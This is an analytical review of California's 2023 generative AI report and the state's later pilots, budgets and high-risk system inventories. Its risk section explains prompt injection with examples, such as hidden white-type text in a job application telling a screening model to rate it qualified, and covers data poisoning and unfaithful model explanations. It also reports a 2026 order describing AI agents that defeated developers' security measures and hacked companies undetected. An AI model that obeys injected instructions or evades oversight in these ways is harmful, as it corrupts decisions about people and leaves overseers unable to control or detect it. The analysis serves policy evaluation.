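# California's November 2023 report on the benefits and risks of generative AI

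## What the report is and why it was written

The State of California's *Benefits and Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence Report* (2023) is a 34-page survey of what generative AI could do for the state's government and what harm it could cause. Generative AI ("GenAI" in the state's documents) is AI that produces new text, images, audio, video or code in response to a request. ChatGPT was the best-known example in 2023. Governor Gavin Newsom called for the report on 6 September 2023 in the State of California's *Executive Order N-12-23* (2023), or "the 2023 order". His office released the report on 21 November.

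ChatGPT had been public for less than a year when Newsom signed the order, and he was wary of regulating early. In May he had told a Los Angeles conference that the biggest mistake politicians can make is to assert themselves "without first seeking to understand", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom wants to shape AI's future. Can California lead the way?*. In the Office of the Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom Signs Executive Order to Prepare California*, he compares the technology with the arrival of the internet and describes the state as "neither frozen by the fears nor hypnotized by the upside". The order's preamble likewise celebrates California's AI industry and lists bioterrorism, cyberattacks, disinformation and discrimination among the dangers.

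The order directed state agencies and put no duty on AI companies. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a child-safety nonprofit, told the Los Angeles Times that real protections would have to come from the legislature.

### What the order asked for and how the team worked

Section 1 of the 2023 order gave four bodies 60 days to draft a report to the governor: the Government Operations Agency, the Governor's Office of Business and Economic Development, the Office of Data and Innovation, and the Department of Technology, which is the state's central IT department. They had to examine the most significant potentially beneficial uses of generative AI by the state. They also had to explain the risks to individuals, communities, government and state workers, with a focus on high-risk uses. The order's example of a high-risk use was a "consequential decision affecting access to essential goods and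 services", which would cover, say, a ruling on whether a family qualifies for public benefits. Section 1 also fixed a minimum list of risks:

- bad actors and poorly guarded government systems
- unintended or emergent effects
- dangers to democratic and legal processes, to public health and safety, and to the economy

The agencies then had to reassess the report regularly for significant developments. The 60-day deadline, 5 November, applied to the draft, and the order set no date for publication.

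Amy Tong, California's secretary of government operations, led the multi-agency team, according to KEYT's *Governor's Office issues initial generative artificial intelligence report on Tuesday*. Her agency, the California Government Operations Agency, published the team's report and, according to its *Generative AI (GenAI) Executive Order* page, leads the state's overall generative AI work.

The team reviewed published research and policy documents and gathered comments from academics, companies, community organisations and other governments. It also worked with practitioners and researchers to compile an inventory of possible uses. The report sets out six groups of benefits drawn from that inventory, with examples, but does not reproduce the inventory itself. The team took seven risk categories from the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST),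 the federal standards body, and added an eighth for effects on workers. It used a scheme from IBM's AI ethics work to help sort risks into those that generative AI shares with earlier AI, those it amplifies and those it creates.

The team did not test a generative tool on a state task, time the existing process for comparison, or estimate what any use would cost or save. It had little time to do so in sixty days, and it called its analysis preliminary and left testing to later pilot projects. But the order had asked for the "most significant" uses, and without measurements the team had no firm basis for choosing them.

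### Generative against conventional AI

The team's three general findings were that generative AI differs from conventional AI and needs a different approach from the state, that it makes valuable new uses possible, and that it raises novel risks. All three depend on a contrast with conventional AI, the report's term for earlier systems built for one or a few set tasks. Generative AI runs on foundation models, large general-purpose models whose training data can span the whole internet. A table in the report compares the two kinds of AI on five criteria, summarized below.

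| Criterion | Conventional AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Solves a specific problem or does a predefined task, using a predefined dataset | Generates new content and outputs not found in the input data |
| Training | Learns patterns from large amounts of structured data, such as tables with fixed fields | Learns from unstructured data, such as free text; further training can fit the model to one business use |
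| Algorithm | Typically rules, decision trees and similar models; the data need more preparation | Flexible neural networks that can take in different kinds of input |
| Typical use | Recognising images, recommending products, spotting anomalies, classifying text, predicting risk | Writing, art, music, video, image synthesis, logical reasoning |
| Evaluation | Task-specific scores such as accuracy, precision and recall | More subjective, and more dependent on human judgment |

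The table works for clear cases. A decision tree that predicts late tax payments and a chatbot that drafts letters differ on every row. Other systems are conventional on some rows and generative on others. Image recognition counts as conventional by its use, but photographs are unstructured data, and neural networks had led that field for a decade. *Vertical Snapshot*, a market study by Burke and Javaheri (2023) for the data company PitchBook, dates the breakthrough to 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet became the first model to identify images from a large tagged database with more than 75% accuracy. The California report itself mentions neural networks as one type of conventional AI in its discussion of explainability.

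Fraud detection is the clearest example of overlap between what the report describes as conventional AI and generative AI. Early in the report, fraud detection tools appear in a list of conventional AI products. A few pages later, a table of tasks for generative AI includes analysing health-care claims or tax filings to detect fraud. Anomaly detection, classification and recommendations are also listed under both kinds of AI. The State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), on buying AI, still includes identifying and preventing fraud among the opportunities that generative AI presents.

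The distinction may be between kinds of model. Fraud detection could then fall on both sides of it without contradiction, because a general-purpose model can do jobs that once needed a specialised one. The table of tasks gives some support to this reading, since it lists finding relationships without hand-written rules or labelled examples as the advantage of generative AI in data analysis.

But then the distinction between generative and conventional AI doesn't fully support the first finding. Suppose a tax office replaces its old fraud detector with a language model. The returns are the same, and a wrongly flagged taxpayer suffers the same harm. The right tests are still the "conventional" ones of precision (the share of flagged returns that are fraudulent) and recall (the share of fraudulent returns that the system flags). But the system can fail in different ways. A language model might,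 for instance, invent a fluent reason for flagging a return. So the distinction helps in asking what could go wrong inside a system, but it is a poor guide to how much is at stake when something does, because that depends on the decision being made.

### Possibilities, promises and borrowed numbers

The report's statements are of different kinds, so anyone checking them three years on has to sort them first. Most are about what is possible. Generative AI "could" analyse traffic patterns to plan routes for buses and waste trucks, "can" summarise meetings, and "may" help bad actors acquire dangerous weapons. None of these statements comes with a date or a probability. If a forecaster gives many events an 80% chance of happening by the end of 2025, we can check whether about 80% of them happened. A single example would confirm a claim that something could happen, but any number of years without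 one would not disprove it.

Some of the report's statements about what generative AI "can" do make stronger claims than others. According to the report, code conversion tools built on foundation models "can accurately translate legacy codebases", for example from COBOL, an old programming language, into modern ones. This is a claim about the tools available in November 2023, and the word "accurately" makes it testable, but the report cites no test alongside it. Useful evidence for claims like this would show whether anyone has since made such a tool work on a real system, and with how many errors.

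The team wrote that guidelines for state use of generative AI would be complete in January 2024, but the California Government Operations Agency dates them to March. The team also promised to "regularly assess and update the findings" as appropriate. The State of California's *Reports* page, whose latest entry dates from July 2025, lists only the original November 2023 edition. Other commitments covered pilot projects, new purchasing terms and staff training. The report also set out interim principles for state employees, who were to use only state-provided tools on approved equipment, keep residents' data out of free services such as ChatGPT, disclose generated content, and check and paraphrase whatever a tool produced.

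The team also took three economic figures from other sources to show how large the industry is and how large its effects could be. Each figure has a narrower or less precise meaning than it appears to have.

The first is a world market for generative AI of $42.6 billion in 2023. Burke and Javaheri produced this estimate in March 2023 by adding up what businesses already budgeted for AI software from outside vendors in "generative-relevant" categories, so it measures a market that generative AI might address. Their data came from August 2022, before ChatGPT existed. One minor category in the sum is fraud-detection software, which the report itself calls conventional. Johnston (2024), an analyst at S&P Global's 451 Research, counted only the revenue of vendors whose packaged software has generative AI at its core, and got $5.1 billion for 2023, roughly an eighth as much. Neither number is wrong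 on its own definition, but Johnston's is much closer to what a reader would take "the global GenAI market" to mean. Johnston also expected faster growth, with revenue rising by 59% a year through 2028, against the 32% a year that took Burke and Javaheri to $98.1 billion in 2026.

The second figure is a warning from Goldman Sachs that generative AI could affect 300 million jobs worldwide. The report links to Toh's CNN story, *300 million jobs could be affected by latest wave of AI*, which gives the figure as "as many as 300 million" full-time jobs that could be "automated in some way". The figure is therefore an upper bound, and it counts jobs in which AI could do some part of the work. The bank's economists estimated that 18% of all work could be computerised. A clerk who hands over a few tasks to AI and keeps the job would be counted in the 300 million, so the number is not a forecast of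 unemployment. The report's word "affected" is accurate, but the next sentence is about the need to train and support workers, so a hurried reader could easily take the figure to mean jobs lost.

The last is that California was home to 35 of the world's top 50 AI companies. The 2023 order makes the same claim. It comes from the Forbes AI 50, a list of promising AI companies. Axios' *AI boom's big winners are all in four states* (2023) counted 35 Californian firms on the list, four from New York, two from Texas and one from Massachusetts. Axios describes the fifty as startups, so the figure covers young companies that Forbes's editors found promising, not the whole industry. The State of California's *Executive Order N-6-26* (2026), on AI and work, lowers the number to 33 and applies it to the top 50 "private" AI companies, which restores part of the missing qualification. California dominates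 among AI startups on either count.

### How the press received it

Reporters mostly summarised the report. The Los Angeles Times' *California examines benefits, risks of using artificial intelligence in state government* repeated the $42.6 billion and 35-company figures without examining them, and quoted Newsom calling the report an "important first step". KEYT, a local station, traced the 35-company figure to Forbes. Route Fifty's *Generative AI has 'significant, beneficial' uses for state government* led with the benefits and described the report as a preliminary look.

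StateScoop's *California publishes first report on generative AI risks, potential use cases* reported that officials sounded optimistic in the press materials, while the bulk of the document was devoted to risks. "Bulk" is a little strong, since the risk analysis fills 13 of the 34 pages, but that is nearly twice the space given to benefits.

Roxana Daneshjou, an AI researcher at Stanford's medical school, told a reporter for KTVU's *California report highlights benefits and risks of generative AI use* that nobody could assume the technology would improve things without testing it, and that the models were not ready for "any kind of standalone decision-making". Jon Gacek of the AI company Veritone was more optimistic in the same broadcast. Gacek accepted the need for regulation and audit standards, and expected people to understand the technology better once they started using it.

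## The benefits it expected and what state projects have shown

The table gives one proposed use for each of the six groups of benefit in the State of California report.

| Expected benefit | A proposed use |
|---|---|
| Summarising and classifying material | Analyse the mood of public comments on a policy and suggest improvements to the service |
| Tailoring services to different people | Find people who claim a tax credit for low earners and might benefit from local job training |
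| Translation and accessible formats | Help experts turn educational materials into audio books, large print or braille |
| Writing and converting software code | Translate programs from an obsolete language into a modern one |
| Finding patterns in data | Assess damage to public infrastructure from drone, satellite and sensor data |
| Environmental efficiency | Model the carbon footprint and water use of a large building project under many scenarios |

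The team also advised officials to prefer projects with the highest potential benefit to those whose benefits "are not significant compared to existing work processes", and to try each one in a controlled pilot first. Showing that a tool improves on existing work requires measuring both. The team promised a standard assessment but set no threshold for "significant".

Five pilots began in May 2024. Two were at the California Department of Transportation (Caltrans), and the others concerned a tax call center, translation, and inspections of health facilities. Nguyễn (2024) reported for the Associated Press, in *California to tap generative AI tools to increase services access*, that the companies received $1 for their proposals and that state workers would test the tools for six months. Nick Maduros, then head of the tax department, said the state would be "out $1" if a tool failed to serve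 the public better. Apart from staff time, the state would therefore lose little money on a poor tool.

### The tax call center

The California Department of Tax and Fee Administration (CDTFA) answered more than 660,000 calls, 17,000 emails and 127,000 chat messages in 2022–23, according to the State of California's *Call center productivity project* page. Its agents work from more than 16,000 pages of reference material. At peak filing times the department moves 280 people from other jobs to help them, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom deploys first-in-the-nation GenAI technologies* (2025). The pilot contract, CDTFA's *Agreement 2023-4207* (2024), set goals of shorter calls, shorter waits and fewer abandoned calls, particularly at those peaks.

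The Sacramento company SymSoft made the tool, which runs on Anthropic's Claude model. During a call, it transcribes the conversation, removes personal information, identifies the caller's question, searches the reference material and drafts an answer. The agent then decides whether the answer is right and, if so, passes it on.

After a ten-month pilot, the department chose SymSoft over a rival vendor. CDTFA's *California Moving Forward with Generative Artificial Intelligence in State Call Center* (2025) reported that the tool had reduced the average time to handle an inquiry, but gave no figure. Thor Dunn, the call center's chief, later told the Sacramento Bee that an initial analysis had found the tool saved 1.5% of agents' time on calls (*In California, an AI Assistant Is Helping Collect Taxes*, carried by Government Technology). The department estimated that this would let it answer over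 10,000 more calls a year.

That estimate seems to come from simple multiplication, since 1.5% of 660,000 calls is 9,900 and 1.5% of the roughly 800,000 questions Dunn counts each year is 12,000. It would hold only if every agent used the tool and spent all the saved time on more calls. The saving is nine seconds on a ten-minute call. Across the center's 120 workers, that adds up to less than two people's time, and the one-year contract cost $444,600. Call volume rises by more than half in the peak months, so a saving this small would barely reduce the need for the 280 extra staff. Dunn still called it a major improvement, and agents may well get faster with practice.

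The evidence on accuracy is harder to interpret. *Experts Urge Caution as State Tax Agencies Deploy Generative AI* (Hollingsworth, 2025) drew on a December 2024 report about the pilot, obtained by the trade publication Tax Notes. The accuracy of the tool's responses fell by 6% in the first phase of testing and rose by 4% in the second, but without the baseline, even the direction of the overall change is uncertain. The tool ended up about 2% less accurate if the second phase started from where the first ended, or 4% more accurate if the testers compared both phases with the same starting point. The agents who tried it worried that newer colleagues would not recognise a wrong or incomplete answer, and almost all of them wanted it to be at least as accurate as a human.

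Taxpayers may have to pay for wrong answers. The department excuses people from tax and penalties that result from its erroneous written advice, but not from its spoken advice. It told Hollingsworth that taxpayers would not receive the AI-assisted answers in writing, although its press release had said that agents would also use the tool for live chat and email. Victoria Noble of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, called the project an "extremely high-risk use case". State officials had rated all five pilots low risk based on the data the tools handled, whereas Noble was considering what happens to someone who acts on a wrong answer.

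The tool went live on 22 August 2025. Agents could choose whether to use it, and about a quarter of them had started by the time Dunn spoke to the Bee. It is unclear whether the department kept it after the twelve-month contract. A year later, *California's latest efficiency wins include access to life-saving heat tools* (Governor of California, 2026) still listed the contract among the state's achievements but gave no results.

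The same release gives several figures for another of the department's products, Quick File, a short online sales-tax return for small businesses that the release does not describe as AI. About 15,000 taxpayers used it in its first peak period. Users reported filing 70% faster, and together they saved 900 hours. A better form can evidently provide some of the benefits that agencies hope to get from a language model. The team's test would not show this, because it compares generative AI with the existing process and not with other ways of improving it.

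### Traffic and road safety

Caltrans put both of its pilots into regular use. Accenture built the traffic tool with OpenAI models supplied by Microsoft, and Deloitte built the road-safety tool with Google's Gemini. Most of the public information about the tools' performance comes from the California Department of Technology's *From Hours to Minutes* (2026). It is unusually detailed, but the department wrote it to win an award from the association of state technology chiefs.

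Traffic Mobility Insights, launched in August 2025, combines seven statewide data systems with nearly 1,500 policy and operational documents. An engineer can type a question in plain English, such as where delays build up on a stretch of highway, and usually gets an answer in under 45 seconds. This used to take hours because someone had to extract the data from each system and reconcile it. The team had asked for this kind of gain over an existing process. The gain is easy to believe, though the entry includes no systematic timings from before and after.

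The entry also reports 95% accuracy in detecting delays at individual measuring stations. This figure alone doesn't show whether the tool is useful, because if traffic at a station flows freely 95% of the time, a detector that never reports a delay is also 95% accurate. Precision and recall, the standard measures for this sort of task, would show how well the tool detects delays. Its more ambitious function is predicting bottlenecks before they form, with a forecast updated every 25 minutes, but the entry gives no accuracy figure for these predictions.

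Road Safety Insights followed in November 2025. It combines more than 30 datasets, including crash records and counts of pedestrians and cyclists, to find dangerous places. It then drafts a "safety investigation digest" with suggested fixes, which an engineer checks. In the first two weeks, nearly 60 engineers produced 560 drafts. Since a digest used to take 20 to 30 hours to compile, the California Department of Technology estimates that the tool saved 11,200 to 16,800 hours of manual work.

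This cannot be a saving in the ordinary sense, because most of the work would not have been done without the tool. Sixty engineers working 40 hours a week have 4,800 hours between them in a fortnight, too few to compile most of those digests by hand. Engineers probably also produced some of the drafts just to try out the tool. The gain is that they can now look at many more places. Its value depends on how many drafts survive checking and how many lead to a safer road, and the entry has no figures on either. A more modest and more convincing claim in the entry comes from an engineer who used to spend "a couple of days" gathering data for an investigation and now has a starting point in minutes.

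There are also no figures for congestion or crashes, the problems that prompted the projects. A year is too short to expect much evidence on crashes. Engineers have to choose a site, design a change and build it, and serious crashes at any one place are rare enough that a real improvement could take years to show. Caltrans has proposed using the tool to evaluate how completed projects affect safety. Smoother traffic might also save fuel, which would count as an environmental benefit, but the entry has no estimate of the savings.

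The two Caltrans contracts cost about $3.5 million, based on the totals in the Bee's story. In May 2026 the governor requested $16.4 million more in the revised budget, including money for seven positions, according to the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The enacted 2026–27 budget provides $7.2 million for one year only, as listed in the State of California's *Transportation* chapter.

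### Translation and health inspections

The other two pilots were not among the three that led to contracts in April 2025.

The California Health and Human Services Agency (CalHHS) wanted faster and more consistent translation for the nearly one in five Californians with limited English. Under its problem statement for vendors, *GenAI Solution for Language Access* (2024), qualified human linguists review and edit all machine translations. Speed should therefore be measured over the whole job, because the agency saves no time if a linguist takes as long to correct a machine's draft as to translate the original.

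Published evidence on this is thin. CHCF (2026), a California health-care foundation, reviewed the literature and interviewed officials, health-system leaders, advocates and vendors. It concludes in its summary that several pilots, including the agency's, suggest "meaningful efficiency gains are possible" when people oversee the AI, but it gives no figures for the agency's pilot. The State of California's *Language access* page still describes the agency as testing the technology, but this is not a reliable sign of the project's current status, because the state's *Generative AI projects* page uses similar wording for the traffic tool, which Caltrans has already launched.

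The health-inspection pilot has clearer results, but it ended less well. Nurses from the California Department of Public Health investigate complaints at care facilities and record violations on a federal form. Their evidence includes handwritten notes, scans and photographs, sometimes running to thousands of pages, and they must know the law well enough to find every rule a facility has broken. The department hoped that AI could read the notes, find the relevant rules and help draft the form.

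Two vendors tried, using public, synthetic or de-identified data. In the presentation *Generative AI in Public Health*, Sanford (2025), one of the department's technology managers, reports that a system combining character recognition with an AI vision model converted handwriting with about 97% accuracy, compared with less than 80% for character recognition alone. This gives the department a good reason to prefer the combined method, but if the 97% refers to words, a 300-word page would still contain about nine mistakes, and one of them could be a drug dose or a date. Sanford also reports positive feedback from users and a "high degree of accuracy" in the finished forms, but gives no figure or comparison with forms that nurses wrote unaided.

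By September 2025 the project's status was "Funding on hold", and the department was building some of the components itself for a future attempt. The department's slides present the test as a success, so the project seems to have stopped because of a lack of funding rather than a failure of the technology.

### Tools for every employee, and one for residents

Since 2025 the state has focused more on general assistants that staff can use for almost any written work. The Department of Technology built Poppy, which gives employees access to ten models from several companies. It draws on state websites and has safeguards to detect personal information. The pilot began on 29 September 2025, and the tool became available statewide on 1 July 2026.

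The California Department of Technology's *Poppy* (2026) announcement reports more than 2,700 pilot users in over 70 departments, while the department's undated page, also titled *Poppy*, gives more than 2,800 employees in 67 departments. The difference matters little because neither count shows how often people used Poppy or whether their work improved. The only benefit the announcement gives is that pilot users reported saving time on high-volume tasks.

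In a trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, Caltrans (2025) valued the time saved at $40,740, assuming six minutes saved per interaction and a wage of $30 an hour. That works out to $3 per interaction, which implies 13,580 interactions. The six-minute figure came from reports by staff testing the tool. People often misjudge how long a task would otherwise have taken, and even a small error in that estimate changes the total when multiplied by thousands of interactions.

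In June 2026 the state also reached an agreement with Anthropic that offers Claude to agencies, cities and counties at half price per user, with free training, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces a first-of-its-kind partnership* (2026). The governor's August release called Claude available to "all state employees", but departments still have to buy it through a central portal, as the California Department of Technology's *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (2026) explains. Its availability therefore doesn't show how many employees use it. The motor-vehicle department already uses Claude to try to cut waiting times, and the health-care department uses it to help administer Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes. The state announced both uses without giving results.

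The two purchases are somewhat at odds, because Poppy already includes Claude and its designers wanted to avoid depending on any one company. That caution has practical relevance, since the federal government treats Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *California gives all state agencies access to Claude at half price* (2026).

AskCA, a prototype assistant for residents, is the closest the state has come to the tailored services that the team imagined. It starts from an event in someone's life, such as losing a home to a wildfire or looking for work, and guides them to the right state and local services. According to the Governor of California's *Government, made easier. Governor Newsom introduces AskCA, a new AI-powered tool* (2026), more than 140 wildfire survivors and recovery leaders, a dozen job seekers and over 100 other people helped with early research and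 testing. In September the state began looking for more volunteers.

AskCA has an advantage over the 2024 pilots because groups outside the government are helping to evaluate it. U.S. Digital Response, a volunteer technology group, designed the method for checking its answers, and Stanford's RegLab is helping to measure its performance. Both are partners in the project, so they are not fully independent. The announcement did not include accuracy scores. The more interesting result would be whether people who use AskCA receive help they would otherwise have missed.

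### Translating old code

None of the five pilots tested the team's claim that AI tools can accurately translate old COBOL programs. A second round of projects, which covered housing, workforce planning and bill analysis, did not test it either.

California does use AI on code in other ways. The Department of Technology and the Office of Emergency Services use Claude to scan state software for weaknesses and patch them. A state water board employee quoted on the Poppy page uses Poppy to examine code and expects to save "hundreds of hours". These jobs are much easier to check than a translation. A programmer can read and test a patch, but a translated benefits system has to reproduce decades of rules, some of them unwritten, and match the old system's results in every case, down to the rounding of cents.

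Running both systems on the same real records and counting the differences would test the claim. AI models are far better at programming in 2026 than they were in 2023, so the claim is more plausible now. But neither the pilots nor the staff tools provide the kind of comparison needed to support the word "accurately".

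## The risks it named and the decisions it called high-risk

The State of California report sorts the risks in each of its eight categories into three classes. A shared risk exists in earlier AI too, at about the same severity and scale. An amplified risk also exists in earlier AI, but generative AI makes it worse, for instance by making an attack cheaper or by reaching more systems. A new risk comes from generative AI's ability to produce convincing text, images, audio and video. The table gives one example of each.

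| Category | Shared | Amplified | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity and reliability | None listed | Models that rely on fixed data become outdated | Hallucination, or invented information presented as true |
| Safety | None listed | Misuse in critical areas such as housing or health care | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Accountability and transparency | Poor audit trails | Vendors that do not disclose the AI inside their products | Unclear liability for harmful generated content |
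| Security and resiliency | Theft of a model | Data poisoning | Prompt injection |
| Explainability and interpretability | Decisions that nobody can explain | Larger and more opaque models | Users who take a model's explanation for logical thinking |
| Privacy | Collecting more data than necessary | Difficulty of erasing personal information from a model | Deepfakes of real people |
| Fairness | Lower accuracy for some groups | Discriminatory recommendations | Weaker performance in languages with little training text |
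| Workforce and labor | Poor conditions for people who label training data | Job losses in some industries | None listed |

The security row shows how the classes work. In model theft, someone copies a model for their own use. A fraud detector can be copied as easily as a chatbot, so the risk is shared. In data poisoning, bad data gets into the training set, through an attack or by accident, and distorts what the model learns. An attacker needs access to tax returns to poison a model trained on them, but a model trained on the open web may learn from a page that anyone could have posted. In prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in material that the model reads, and the model follows it. For example, a job applicant might add a line in white type telling the model to rate the application as qualified. A decision tree that reads a few fixed fields cannot follow such an instruction.

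The classes could help a security officer decide whether existing controls are enough, but the team did not apply them consistently. The report's security table lists data poisoning as an amplified risk. The text below it describes bad training data as a risk common to both kinds of AI, then includes poisoning among the "unique attacks" on generative systems. The classes also show how new a risk is, not how severe it is. An old, shared risk can easily be the worst one in a project, and the team gave the categories no weights.

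### Four expectations tested

The team expected generative models to get worse when developers train them on text that models have written, a problem called model collapse. A model tends to reproduce common patterns and miss rare ones, so its output is a little narrower than the text it learned from. A second model trained on that output loses more of the rare material, and after enough rounds little variety is left. The report conflates model collapse with a different problem, a model's knowledge going out of date, and predicts that performance "will worsen over time".

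Developers have since used a great deal of synthetic text without a general decline in model quality. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 language models on web pages, synthetic text and mixtures of the two. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased and two-thirds ordinary web pages reached the same error on unseen text five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Textbook-style text that a model had composed from short prompts was less useful. Models trained only on it did notably worse, and some mixtures that included it showed the pattern that collapse theory predicts. This may be because a rephrased page keeps what a person wrote, while most of a synthetic textbook's content comes from the model. However, these experiments covered a single round of training,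 and the theory is mainly about repeated rounds.

*It's All Training* (2026), by the AI company PleIAs and several universities, describes models trained entirely on synthetic text generated from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. One of these models beat otherwise identical models trained on ordinary Wikipedia pages or educational documents by at least 16 percentage points on multiple-choice tests. Unsurprisingly, given so few sources, it lagged well behind a comparable commercial model on tests of broad web knowledge. Many recent major models also rely on some rephrased text, according to the paper.

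Model collapse remains a theoretical concern. *Context Collapse* (2026), a survey, describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further, but concludes that developers can avoid catastrophic outcomes if they accumulate data carefully. Collapse is therefore a danger of careless training, and the report was wrong to present it as something that simply happens to generative models as they age. California mostly buys its models, so this is also largely a problem for its vendors.

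The team also warns that a model asked to explain an answer may give reasons that had little to do with how it reached the answer. This matters directly to residents, because someone who loses a benefit needs the real reason in order to appeal. The report cites a 2023 paper on the problem, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*.

The experiments in *It's All Training* show one way a model's written reasoning can have little to do with its answers. The model that wrote the reasoning for the training data could see the source passage, so the new models learned to imitate a writer that already had the answer. When the researchers retrained a model without this reasoning, its accuracy fell from 42.2% to 41.8% on multiple-choice questions and from 24.3% to 22.0% on open-ended ones. The reasoning evidently contributed very little to the multiple-choice answers. This fits the team's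 warning, but the evidence comes from a small model and is indirect, because the experiment measured whether the reasoning helped, not whether it accurately described how the model reached its answers.

Two state projects listed in the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) show how prompt injection could affect a government decision. In spring 2025, a California State University campus began building a customized GPT to identify job applicants who met the minimum qualifications. Applicants write the text that the model judges, so any of them could hide instructions in white type. The Department of Cannabis Control is developing a tool that uses an OpenAI model to judge whether a package might appeal to children, and a manufacturer could print instructions for the model on the package.

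The cannabis department tested its tool for security weaknesses and compared its results with inspectors' on hundreds of images. The university listed human review as its only safeguard. Neither entry mentions a test for hidden instructions or an actual attack. The report was right that generative AI would bring this weakness into government work, but the entries give no basis for estimating how often an attack would succeed.

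The team wrote that generative AI "may enable" people to design, make or acquire weapons. California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, which Newsom signed on 18 September 2026, refers to "multiple instances of apparent attempts by individuals to use AI products to create bioweapons". This is evidence that people try, but it doesn't show that AI gave them help they could not have found in a library or through a search engine, which is the harder part of the team's claim to support. The order doesn't identify any case, describe how far anyone got, or mention chemical weapons.

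### The missing risk

AI agents are systems that pursue a goal over many steps, choosing and carrying out actions with little human direction. According to the same order, agents had worked "at times independently and at times collectively" to defeat their developers' security measures and hack other companies, in some cases undetected for months. The 2023 report does not discuss such behavior.

The report comes close to this in places. Its security risks include harmful code that runs through a model and prompts that make a model take "undesirable actions". But in each case a person is attacking the model or using it to attack someone else, whereas the agents in the 2026 order were themselves the attackers. Even the "emergent capabilities" in the report's introduction to the risks are dangerous because they "can be misused".

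The report's omission of agents is understandable, since they were a much smaller part of AI use in November 2023, but the omission makes its advice less useful. The report relies heavily on people checking what a model produces, which works for a draft letter. An agent, however, may take hundreds of actions before it produces anything for a person to check, and some of those actions may be impossible to undo.

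### What makes a decision high-risk

The team took its definition of high risk from the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 302* (2023), which Newsom had signed five weeks before the report came out. The law requires the Department of Technology to keep an inventory of high-risk automated decision systems. A system must meet two criteria to count as high-risk.

Under the law, a system is high-risk if it is an automated decision system used for decisions with a "legal or similarly significant effect", such as those that materially affect access to housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice. The law defines an automated decision system as a process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that issues "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation. The output must assist or replace a person's discretionary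 decision and materially affect people. Spam filters, firewalls, calculators and databases do not count.

Because the definition includes the word "assist," it applies even when an employee makes the final decision. It depends on the decision rather than the kind of AI, so it covers a simple statistical score as well as a language model.

But the report quotes only the second test and omits the requirement that the output be simplified. That requirement suits scoring tools better than generative AI. A language model's label of "ineligible" is clearly simplified output. But if the model writes a four-page summary of the applicant's file, and a caseworker relies on it to refuse the claim, the agency could argue that the law does not apply.

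The report sets out three levels of oversight:

- For low-risk systems, agencies can make do with standard monitoring and light evaluation. They can track how many employees use a tool, what they think of it, how much time it saves and how good its output is.
- Moderate-risk systems need systematic monitoring and short evaluations that compare the work with and without the tool.
- High-risk systems need intensive evaluation before release, including whether the tool is necessary at all, and "red-teaming", in which testers deliberately try to make it fail. Agencies should then keep monitoring the system, collect feedback from the public and give people a way to appeal.

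Only the top risk level has a definition, so agencies must decide for themselves where to draw the line between low and moderate risk. The team also suggested that voluntary use by staff is a sign that a low-risk tool is effective. This is a weak sign, because people may like a tool that saves them effort and miss its mistakes.

On benefits eligibility, the report goes further and calls it "critical" to have a human reviewer wherever generative AI contributes to a decision. Elsewhere it warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation too readily. A reviewer with this bias adds little protection. Review works better when the reviewer has the time, evidence and authority to disagree.

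### From no high-risk systems to six

The law tested California's definition directly by requiring every state agency to apply it. The California Department of Technology published the first results in its *High-Risk Automated Decision System* report in January 2025. Of 204 agencies, 198 replied, and none reported a high-risk system.

This was hard to believe. When legislators considered the bill in March 2023, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *AB 302 (Ward)* (2023), noted that California's prisons used COMPAS, a commercial tool for assessing prisoners. It also quoted the bill's author on the use of automated systems to detect unemployment fraud. Yet the corrections and employment departments both answered no to the survey.

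The employment department's answer was especially odd because it had already used automated checks that clearly affected people's lives. It hired Thomson Reuters in December 2020 to check claims for signs of fraud, according to its response on the California State Auditor's *Employment Development Department* page. Around the end of that year, it stopped payments on 1.1 million claims flagged as possibly fraudulent. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2022) found that more than 600,000 of them were legitimate, so at most about 45% could have been fraudulent. The legitimate claimants missed weeks of payments before their claims were confirmed.

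Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, told CalMatters in May 2025 that agencies had to interpret the law for themselves. "I only know what they report back up to us," he said. The California Department of Technology's *Frequently Asked Questions* page tells agencies that need help with the law to ask their own lawyers. Deirdre Mulligan, a law and technology scholar at Berkeley, was surprised that agencies reported no high-risk systems, because the law mentions scores and tools that assign risk scores are everywhere. Legislative staff had also estimated that assessing the state's consequential algorithms would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, which suggests that such systems do exist.

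The second inventory, published in June 2026, covered 182 agencies, fewer than the first, mainly because the department counted California State University as one agency instead of surveying its campuses separately. This time four agencies reported eight systems.

| System | Agency | What it does | Status | Generative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Corrections | Scores prisoners' needs and suggests rehabilitation programs | In use | No |
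| California Static Risk Assessment | Corrections | Predicts the likelihood of a felony arrest within three years of release | In use | No |
| Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System | Corrections | Recommends responses to parole violations and whether to end parole | In use | No |
| Proctorio | State University | Flags possible cheating in online exams | In use | No |
| Turnitin AI writing detection | State University | Estimates whether AI wrote a student's work | In use | No |
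| Thomson Reuters fraud detection | Employment | Ranks unemployment claims by risk of fraud | In use | No |
| Cannabis Product Image Analyzer | Cannabis Control | Checks whether packaging might appeal to children | In development | Yes |
| Customized GPT | State University | Identified job applicants with the minimum qualifications | Discontinued | Yes |

The last column is based on the agencies' descriptions. The agencies describe none of the six systems in use as generative, although Turnitin's tool exists because students use generative AI. Most of the systems are scoring tools of the kind the 2023 report calls conventional.

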